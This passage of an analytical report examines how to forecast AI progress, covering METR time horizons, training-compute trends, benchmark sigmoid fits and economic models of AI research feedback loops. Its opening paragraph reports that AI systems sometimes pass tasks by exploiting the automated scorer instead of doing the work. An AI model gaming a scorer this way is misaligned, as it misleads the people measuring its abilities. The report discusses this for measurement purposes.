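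Cheating adds another uncertainty, because software scores the tasks and a system can sometimes pass by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. METR has to decide how to count such runs, and the decision matters because the success curves are shallow. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so near the 50% point each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points. Counting another five runs in every hundred as passes would therefore raise the horizon by half a doubling, or about 40%. If newer systems cheat more often, counting those runs as passes bends the trend upwards, while counting them as failures can bend it downwards, because some of those systems could have completed the task honestly.

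METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, also added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that AI systems are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a difference in level, but finding out whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding would require running the same tests on several generations of systems.

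### Slower growth on real research tasks?

Naam claims that growth on real research tasks lags behind the forecasts, citing data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He blames the gap on how researchers build benchmarks. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

Earlier evidence supports a gap in level more than a gap in growth. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But among tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner ones. These results don't settle the question for research, because none of METR's tasks scored above 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper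 would score between 9 and 15.

Naam's comparison of growth at OpenAI covers only four months, from June to October 2026. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons would not quite double in that period, so a twofold error in either measurement could hide all of that growth. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since people tend to give AI systems harder work as the systems improve. Part of the gap may also come from the forecasts he uses, some of which estimate the horizons of recent systems from their ECI scores. He has little or no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest recent acceleration.

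## How have fitted curves fared against later data?

Some fitted curves are old enough to be tested over a much longer period than Naam's four months at OpenAI. The fairest tests use curves that were fixed before the new data arrived.

### Training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, fitted an exponential to 15 AI systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years since 2018. In the 2022 paper *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results using a dataset of 123 systems. They concluded that both analyses had too few systems and had treated two separate trends as one.

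| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015–2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3-fold |

The break around 2010 is clear, and moving it to 2012 hardly changes the later growth rate. The large-scale trend is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues decided by intuition which systems belonged to it and justified the choice afterwards. They also warned that the trend's slower growth might be noise.

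Epoch AI later tripled the number of compute estimates. Using data to May 2024, it found that compute for notable systems had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). Growth since the February 2022 study was 4.4-fold a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of new data were a weak test of the old trend.

Epoch AI compared a simple exponential with a hyperbolic curve and with exponentials that change slope or jump. Across all notable systems, BIC slightly favoured the simple exponential, although it favoured the hyperbolic curve in 24% of resamples. For systems that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, BIC strongly favoured a slowdown around 2018, to growth of 4.2-fold a year. The same database therefore supports either steady growth or a slowdown, depending on which systems the analyst includes.

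The next table shows forecasts calculated from the published rates. Each forecast starts from the largest system at the time, except the one for Sevilla and colleagues, which starts from the end of their large-scale trend line. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations.

| Growth rate applied | Target | Years ahead | Forecast | Estimated actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez: 11.5-fold | GPT-3 | 2.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²³ | about 400 times too high |
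| Lyzhov: at most 1.4-fold | Gemini Ultra | 3.5 | at most 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | at least 50 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large scale: 2.3-fold | GPT-4 | 1.1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10 times too low |
| Epoch AI, notable systems to June 2020: 3.2-fold | Gemini Ultra | 3.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 times too low |
| Epoch AI, top ten to June 2020: 6.9-fold | Gemini Ultra | 3.5 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 times too high |
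| Epoch AI, data to May 2024: 4- to 5-fold | Grok 4 | 1.6 | 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10% too low to 30% too high |

Not all of these rates were meant as forecasts, and the compute figures for recent systems are estimates. AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system from 2017, explains much of the two largest errors. It used far more compute than other systems of its day, mostly on simulated games. Amodei and Hernandez overestimated growth because their data ended near this peak, while Lyzhov underestimated it by comparing later systems with the same peak.

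The intervals in Epoch AI's two forecasts from data to June 2020 both missed the actual growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, which was 4.3-fold a year. The 90% interval for notable systems ended at 3.8, and the one for the top ten began at 5.9. Each interval accounted for noise around one trend but not for uncertainty about which systems to include.

OpenAI's GPT series departed from its trend in 2025. Each earlier generation had been roughly 100 times as large as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the training that follows a model's learning from its main body of data. That comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's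 projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so total development compute probably kept growing.

One developer's change of course didn't end the wider trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run. Its *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, gives 4.4-fold a year for notable systems since 2010. There appear to be no public estimates for the closed frontier systems of 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the trend has continued, or whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI expected.

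### Sigmoid forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have a known ceiling, which should make them easier to forecast than compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Two fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating scores directly to release date or training compute. The other four fitted a straight line to a general measure of capability, then used a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score. The measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, or PC-1, a single number summarising a system's results on many benchmarks.

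The study divided 38 language models into four groups by date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used the fits to predict the next group. The table gives the typical error for frontier systems, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through Elo | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
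| Through PC-1 | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

The two best methods put the ceiling on benchmark scores and let capability rise in a straight line, as the ECI formula does. But some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts. Single tasks are also harder to predict than averages. In a 2024 study they cite, David Owen could predict average performance across many tasks from compute, but not performance on individual tasks.

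In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they expected 54% from a simple agent and 87% from the best available one. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they expected 55% and 66% respectively. They forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

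Extending a sigmoid towards its ceiling is risky even when the ceiling looks certain. The SWE-bench forecasts assumed a ceiling of 100%, which was probably too high, so they are hard to score. OpenAI audited 138 problems that AI systems often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that fixed every problem correctly, without knowing which fix the tests expected, might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training, so a score of 87% or 90% could partly reflect memory.

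### A benchmark that went from 5% to 98%

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and the corrected one has 43.

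A forecaster who knew at the launch that the score would follow a logistic with a ceiling of 100% would still need to know its steepness. The steepness is the yearly rise in the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). All the curves in the table start at 5%.

| Rise in log odds per year | Months until the score reaches 50% | Score after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 | 23% |
| 3 | 12 | 64% |
| 6 | 6 | 98% |

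The actual scores imply a steepness of about 5.7 a year and a midpoint in early 2026. Nobody could have inferred this from the first score. Five per cent of 50 problems is two or three correct answers, and one answer more or less moves the midpoint by under two months in the middle row, whereas doubling the steepness moves it by six months and halving it by 12. Scores from older, weaker systems wouldn't have helped much, because a system that solves none of the 50 problems could still have a true success rate of up to 6%.

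*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method is the basis of the ECI, describes a bias that makes such forecasts too cautious. New benchmarks have few high scores, so most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the sigmoid. The fit then tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty and put the midpoint too late. Sandberg and colleagues found the opposite error when the ceiling was unknown, because their fits tended to put the midpoint close to the present. Knowing the ceiling can therefore reverse the direction of the error without removing it.

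Combining many benchmarks worked better. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier capability using data up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and extended it. The line slightly underestimated capability over the next year. They had deliberately chosen the worst moment for the forecast, so this is encouraging evidence for straight-line forecasts over one year, even across a break in the trend.

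Their current straight-line trend reaches a capability of C = 2.93 in February 2026, which their formula for the time horizon in minutes, exp(3.69C − 4.58), converts to 8.5 hours. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the forecast was half a doubling too low after a few months. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve for time horizon, with a ceiling near four hours, failed over a similar period.

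### Longer records from other technologies

No AI capability series is long enough to test a ten-year forecast, but series for other technologies are. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They used only record-setting values and fitted the growth equation dy/dt = ry^p with a free exponent p. Unlike most analysts of AI trends, they allowed errors close together in time to be correlated.

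The estimated p was significantly above 1 in all six series, so growth was faster than exponential, but the data didn't determine the kind of acceleration. By BIC, the hyperbolic curve lost to an exponential with one change of slope in five series and beat a double exponential in four. These differences were small, and the singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

The results from Nagy and colleagues are the best evidence for long-run acceleration in technology, but they don't show that the curves forecast well, because the team fitted every curve to the whole record. Nagy and colleagues warned that such fits don't reliably predict the future. They expected the curve with one break to predict poorly, since more breaks could follow.

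In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. At each date, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. The formulas included Moore's law (cost falls exponentially with time), Wright's law (cost falls as a power of cumulative production) and combinations of production and time.

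Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their forecasts were similar because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined both laws, fitted past data well but made such large errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter did worse at long range. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

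The 2013 results support simple curves over flexible ones, but they can't be used to rank exponential, logistic and superexponential trends, because none of the six formulas had a ceiling or built-in acceleration. A record of a few decades can also look exponential even if growth accelerates over a century. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

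A solar forecast in the 2013 study shows how quickly the errors grow. Nagy and colleagues used data from 1977 to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Those ranges show the typical error, so actual costs should often fall outside them.

### Forecasts that assumed a slowdown

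Between an exponential and a logistic there is a milder option, the damped trend. It multiplies the growth rate by a constant φ below 1 at every step, so the total growth after h years is

b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h),

where b is the latest yearly growth. With b at two doublings and φ at 0.9, the forecast is 7.4 doublings after five years instead of 10. In the M-competitions, a series of large forecasting contests begun by the statistician Spyros Makridakis, damped trends have usually been more accurate than undamped ones. Most of those series came from business and economics, and the contests forecast annual data at most six years ahead. The result supports a little damping when the analyst knows nothing special about a series.

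Forecasters can also assume too much of a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the International Energy Agency kept predicting in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* that additions of solar power would level off, while they continued to grow. The essay finds the same mistake in United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline flattening soon.

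These failures are striking but not fully independent. Successive editions of one report share methods and staff, so ten similar errors may reflect a single wrong assumption. Official forecasts have also been too optimistic about other technologies. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by about a factor of three for several decades.

Growth sometimes levels off. The essay's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have predicted that limit from the physics of the engines, but not from a curve fitted to the earlier records.

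### Base rates for each shape

For forecasts of one to three years, these cases favour extending the recent growth rate, provided the analyst has enough systems and no single outlier dominates the record. The better compute forecasts were within a factor of about six over 3.5 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* calls exponential trends in technology "surprisingly common", but it adds little independent evidence because it cites the 62 technologies in the 2013 study for this claim.

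A score with a maximum must level off, and an epidemic usually does. In the technology and AI cases here that had no known ceiling, nobody correctly estimated one from the curve alone. Past data from the six long technology series strongly support superexponential growth, but superexponential forecasts have had no comparable success. Von Foerster's population formula came closest, but within a decade the growth rate had begun to fall, while the formula required it to keep rising.

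Breaks in trend are common enough to need a probability of their own. Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for a process that nobody understands. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t/(t + s).

The median remaining time then equals t, the time elapsed so far, while the mean is infinite. Counting AI's present era from 2019 gives t = 7 and a 22% chance of a change within two years. Counting from the ECI break of April 2024 instead gives a t of about 2.5 and doubles the chance to 44%. Over five years, the chance is 42% counting from 2019 and 67% counting from April 2024.

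Lindy's law doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it changes. Training compute sped up around 2010 and slowed at the frontier around 2018, while the ECI sped up in 2024. Three changes are far too few to estimate how often trends speed up when they change, and analysts may also report too many accelerations. Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress and found that their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If one trend in five really accelerated and the method detected every acceleration, only 40% of its detections would be correct.

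Selection affects the other shapes too. To enter the 2013 database, a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data for an unchanged unit, so a product that stalled and disappeared after six years couldn't qualify. If 40 of 100 trends leveled off early and half of those left records that were too short, the database would contain 80 trends, of which 20 (25%) leveled off early, instead of the true 40%. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that had not improved significantly, which also biases the sample against trends that level off.

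Lists of famous forecasting mistakes tend to reflect the views of whoever compiles them. Someone arguing against predicting ceilings too early might cite solar forecasts, while a sceptic of continued rapid growth could cite the 3.4-month doubling time and the population singularity. Both lists omit the unremarkable forecasts that turned out about right. AI series also have a selection problem, because analysts started to follow them closely after they had grown unusually fast. Such series are more likely than average to slow down, so the probability of a slowdown should be somewhat higher than the surviving technology records suggest.

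## Can theories of AI feedback loops supply the prior over curves?

When the Bayes factor between two curves is close to 1, their posterior probabilities stay close to their priors. For the public ECI frontier, BIC favours the straight line over the quadratic by only 1.8 to 1. An analyst who gave the quadratic a prior probability of 20% ends at 12%, and one who gave it 80% ends at 69%. Other technologies are only a rough guide to how often trends accelerate, so some forecasters take their prior from economic theory about whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own improvement.

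### From research returns to a growth exponent

Economists often describe innovation with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. For AI it reads

dS/dt = S^(1−b) L^a,

where S is the quality of AI software and L is research labour. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, and it is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−b)L^a, which falls as S rises unless labour grows too.

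While humans do the research, L grows at a rate n that depends on hiring. S grows at a steady rate g = (a/b)n when the two effects cancel. The ratio a/b, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. They count software as twice as good if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would. L is then proportional to S, and substituting S for L gives

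dS/dt ∝ S^(1 + a − b).

This is the flexible growth equation again, with p = 1 + a − b. Growth is hyperbolic if a is larger than b, so acceleration requires returns above 1. The table uses b = 0.5 and a first doubling time of six months.

| | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | the same | 11% longer |
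| Doublings after two years | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Doublings after five years | 16 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Singularity | after 7.5 years | never | never |

How sharply the curve bends depends on b as well as on the returns, a/b, because p − 1 equals b(a/b − 1). Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work, which means setting a = 1. With returns of 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and with returns of 3 it takes 37% less time. They start from a doubling time of one month because they assume a huge AI workforce would already have sped up research. Even with returns of 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold within a year before progress slowed, so a fast first year after automation would not show that growth was hyperbolic.

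METR and Epoch AI also measure quantities other than S. If the time horizon rises as S^k, its exponent is 1 + (p − 1)/k. The horizon accelerates whenever S does and has the same singularity date, but an analyst can't simply copy p from one series to the other.

### What past research returned

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated returns in five areas of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. The table's central estimates are the rounded ones that Eth and Davidson use.

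| Field | Central estimate of returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |

Three of the four intervals include 1. The chess data are the best of the five and give the only central estimate below 1, but the programs didn't rely on deep learning. Computer vision is closer to modern AI, but its measure of research input is crude because it counts everyone who published on both computer vision and deep learning.

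Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for AI as a whole. They would raise them by up to a factor of two to account for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. Their best guess is 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements, so the upper end is much less well supported than the vision estimate. They also divide the 28% yearly improvement of typical algorithms by the 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4, but they advise readers to treat that number with particular caution. Erdil and colleagues found that dividing growth rates this way probably overstates the returns in chess substantially.

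*GATE* (2025), an economic simulation of AI automation, requires separate values for a and b. It uses an estimate of returns from the same research, about 1.25, and sets a to 0.4 and b to 0.32, so p would be 1.08 under full automation. The uncertainty range for b spans roughly a factor of ten.

### Does research need more computing power?

All these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they could run more experiments, the estimates overstate labour's contribution. If labour and experimental compute each have half the weight in research effort, holding compute fixed halves a, and returns must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing time to test, extra AI researchers add nothing and p falls to 1 − b.

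Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run, stop failed runs early and learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The reply is weaker if only experiments close to the size of the best system are informative, because those experiments get bigger as systems improve, which can cancel out the reduction in compute. Attempts to settle this by measuring how easily labour replaces compute have been inconclusive.

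Training time is another possible bottleneck, because a leading system takes months to train. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But the part used to shorten runs can't also increase capability, so the need for shorter runs probably delays an explosion and makes it less likely.

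With fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best-guess range for returns to 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming social factors don't prevent it. The next table turns each of two ranges into a prior on shape by treating it as the 90% interval of a distribution that is bell-shaped on a log scale. It assumes b = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months. A p between 0.95 and 1.05 counts as close to exponential because such a curve stays within about two doublings of the exponential for five years.

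| Range for returns | Slowing | Close to exponential | Accelerating | Singularity within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–2.4 (computer vision) | 9% | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| 0.5–2 (fixed compute) | 40% | 19% | 41% | 26% |

These probabilities apply only once AI does all the research. An analyst who gives that a 50% chance within her forecast period should halve the second row's 41% and put about 20% on this kind of acceleration. The choice of row matters more than any Bayes factor so far computed from AI data for smooth acceleration against a straight line.

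### A loop that is too weak to sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the more realistic case in which AI does only part of the research. Acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in human labour or compute, if

returns × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

The last factor is about 6.5, estimated by comparing ECI with training compute across systems. Returns are set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Research productivity must therefore rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point.

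Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and they think even this is an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

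Their conclusion depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, for which they list several published estimates. Changing only the estimate used gives these thresholds.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns | Required productivity gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would be enough. The calculation also assumes that research inputs still triple each year. They may be growing faster, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

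A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If human labour and compute keep growing at their old rates, software growth eventually settles at 1/(1 − G) times the rate it would have without feedback, where G is the left side of the condition. The 9% figure gives G = 0.56 and growth 2.3 times as fast. On a chart, the curve bends from one exponential to a faster one, with no singularity. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop that never becomes self-sustaining.

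### Cotra's argument from a doubled pace

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion from METR's finding, adding an assumption at each step of her argument. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and has not seen the unredacted version.

| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress | about 2 times | The AECI measures capability, and AI caused most of the change |
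| Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must account for the change | algorithms improve 2–3 times as fast | Capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute |
| Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour | labour is worth 4–9 times as much | Labour and experimental compute have equal weight, so the uplift is the square |
| Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner | about 10 times today | Diminishing returns have built up over several months |
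| Better systems speed up researchers further | superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation | The acceleration compounds |

The labour figure is very sensitive to the early steps. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, a doubled pace means that algorithms now improve three times as fast, and the labour uplift is ninefold if labour has half the weight. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace gives uplifts from 2.6 to 25. With a doubled pace, the uplift is fivefold if labour has two-thirds of the weight and 27-fold if it has one-third.

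Diminishing returns widen the range again. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year, returns are 1, and the faster pace began all at once. After six months, an initial uplift of four would have to reach 12 to keep that pace, and an initial uplift of nine would have to reach 81. With returns of 2, they would have to reach 7 and 27. A gradual start lowers these figures, but tenfold is still towards the low end of what Cotra's assumptions imply, so progress would slow again if the uplift stopped rising at ten. Compounding requires each new system to raise productivity by more than harder ideas reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that threshold.

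Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported. But according to Infobae, METR considers those answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the company's. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* argues that asking how long today's work would take without AI exaggerates the benefit, because people move towards tasks where AI helps most, including some they couldn't do before. In the spring, Todd thought researchers' gains were probably too small to explain Mythos. Only one of 18 researchers surveyed at Anthropic considered Mythos a substitute for an entry-level research scientist.

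The self-reports doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal system, and this increase is more interesting than their level. If true productivity also doubled, the loop would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer system was less than about five ECI points better. Bias in the self-reports could cancel out of this comparison, but only if people's choice of tasks stayed the same.

The analysis of bottlenecks matters most for the final step, but it is redacted, so outsiders can't check it. METR's own view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the public report "is missing too much". Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence. But forecasters who knew the theory had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher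 Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

The report substantially changed other forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that Lifland's median date for an AI system that can do all parts of AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone in the AI Futures Project's update now expects such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

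The weakest step in the argument is from a doubled pace to compounding. The earlier steps support a large labour uplift, though not a precise figure. But G could be above or below 1 even if the uplift is large.

### Grounds for levelling off

Training compute can't keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it grows four- to fivefold a year, while the world's AI chip capacity grows 3.3-fold. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs. If its research compute grew only as fast as the world's chip capacity, final training runs would need all of it after about seven years, and would crowd out experiments well before then.

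Money sets a similar limit. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Spending that started at 0.1% of world output and tripled every year would equal all of it in just over six years. Investors can fund losses for a while, and better AI could enlarge the economy, but unless it does, growth in spending has to slow within a decade. Revenue can also strengthen the loop by paying for more chips. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times early in 2026, but Todd doubted that this could last because there wasn't enough compute to meet demand.

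Electricity supply and politics may limit growth sooner. At least 20 American data centre projects ended in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and over three years developers dropped projects worth $85 billion. Training data could also run short. Filtering training text seems to give a one-time gain, but AI systems might be able to build new practice tasks for later training.

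These limits mostly imply slower growth, and a logistic with a fixed ceiling needs a stronger argument. Because g = (a/b)n, halving the growth rate of research inputs eventually halves the growth rate of software. If all inputs stopped growing and AI added nothing, S would still rise as a power of time. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case that does produce a ceiling. If algorithmic gains help only in larger training runs, capability stops rising soon after compute does, however good the algorithms become. They consider it well established that past gains favoured large scales, but nobody has shown that the effect is this strong.

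A loop can also run out of easy improvements. Suppose a training run has two stages with equal costs, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage 100 times as efficient cuts the total cost by just under half. The trend would accelerate briefly and then return to slow growth, a pattern none of the three standard curves can represent.

Physical limits look more distant. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs used close to 10²⁶ in early 2025. If the brain estimate is roughly right, matching the efficiency of human learning would by itself be a 100-fold gain.

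Governments and companies may also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for this, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A pause would be a changepoint, and no curve fitted to earlier scores can predict its date. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might instead tighten restrictions whenever progress seems too fast and relax them when it seems too slow, as many countries did with lockdowns that kept the spread of COVID-19 near its threshold. Adjusting AI restrictions this way would be a reason to expect p to stay near 1.

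### Using the same evidence twice

A prior has to come from evidence that the likelihood doesn't contain. If an analyst starts with even odds and a series favours acceleration by 6 to 1, she should end with an 86% probability of acceleration. But if she had already raised her prior to 86% after reading a report about that series, fitting the series herself would count the same evidence twice and bring her to 97%.

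Cotra's argument starts from the AECI, so an analyst who bases a prior on that argument can't count the AECI as new evidence. The public ECI is not independent either, since it includes many of the same Anthropic systems. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration overlaps less with the evidence, because it uses differences in ECI between systems but not the bend in the trend over time. The estimates for chess and computer vision avoid the problem but are less relevant.

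Forecasts made before the data arrived can also supply the prior. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. An analyst can update those probabilities on everything published since, or fit the research inputs, productivity data and capability scores together in one calculation, which uses each observation once.

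A subtler mistake is to use the old trend to predict growth after AI takes over the research. While humans still do all the work, software in the two cases from the start, with returns of 1.2 and 0.7, doubles every six months if research effort doubles every 7.2 months in the first and every 4.2 months in the second. The two records of S are then identical, so the Bayes factor between the cases is exactly 1 however long the records run. After full automation, the first accelerates towards a singularity and the second slows down. A long exponential record is therefore weak evidence against later acceleration, and an upward bend while AI takes over part of the work is weak evidence for a singularity.

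Data on research inputs would distinguish the two cases long before capability scores would. But developers publish little of this data, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much of developers' research spending goes on running AI systems.
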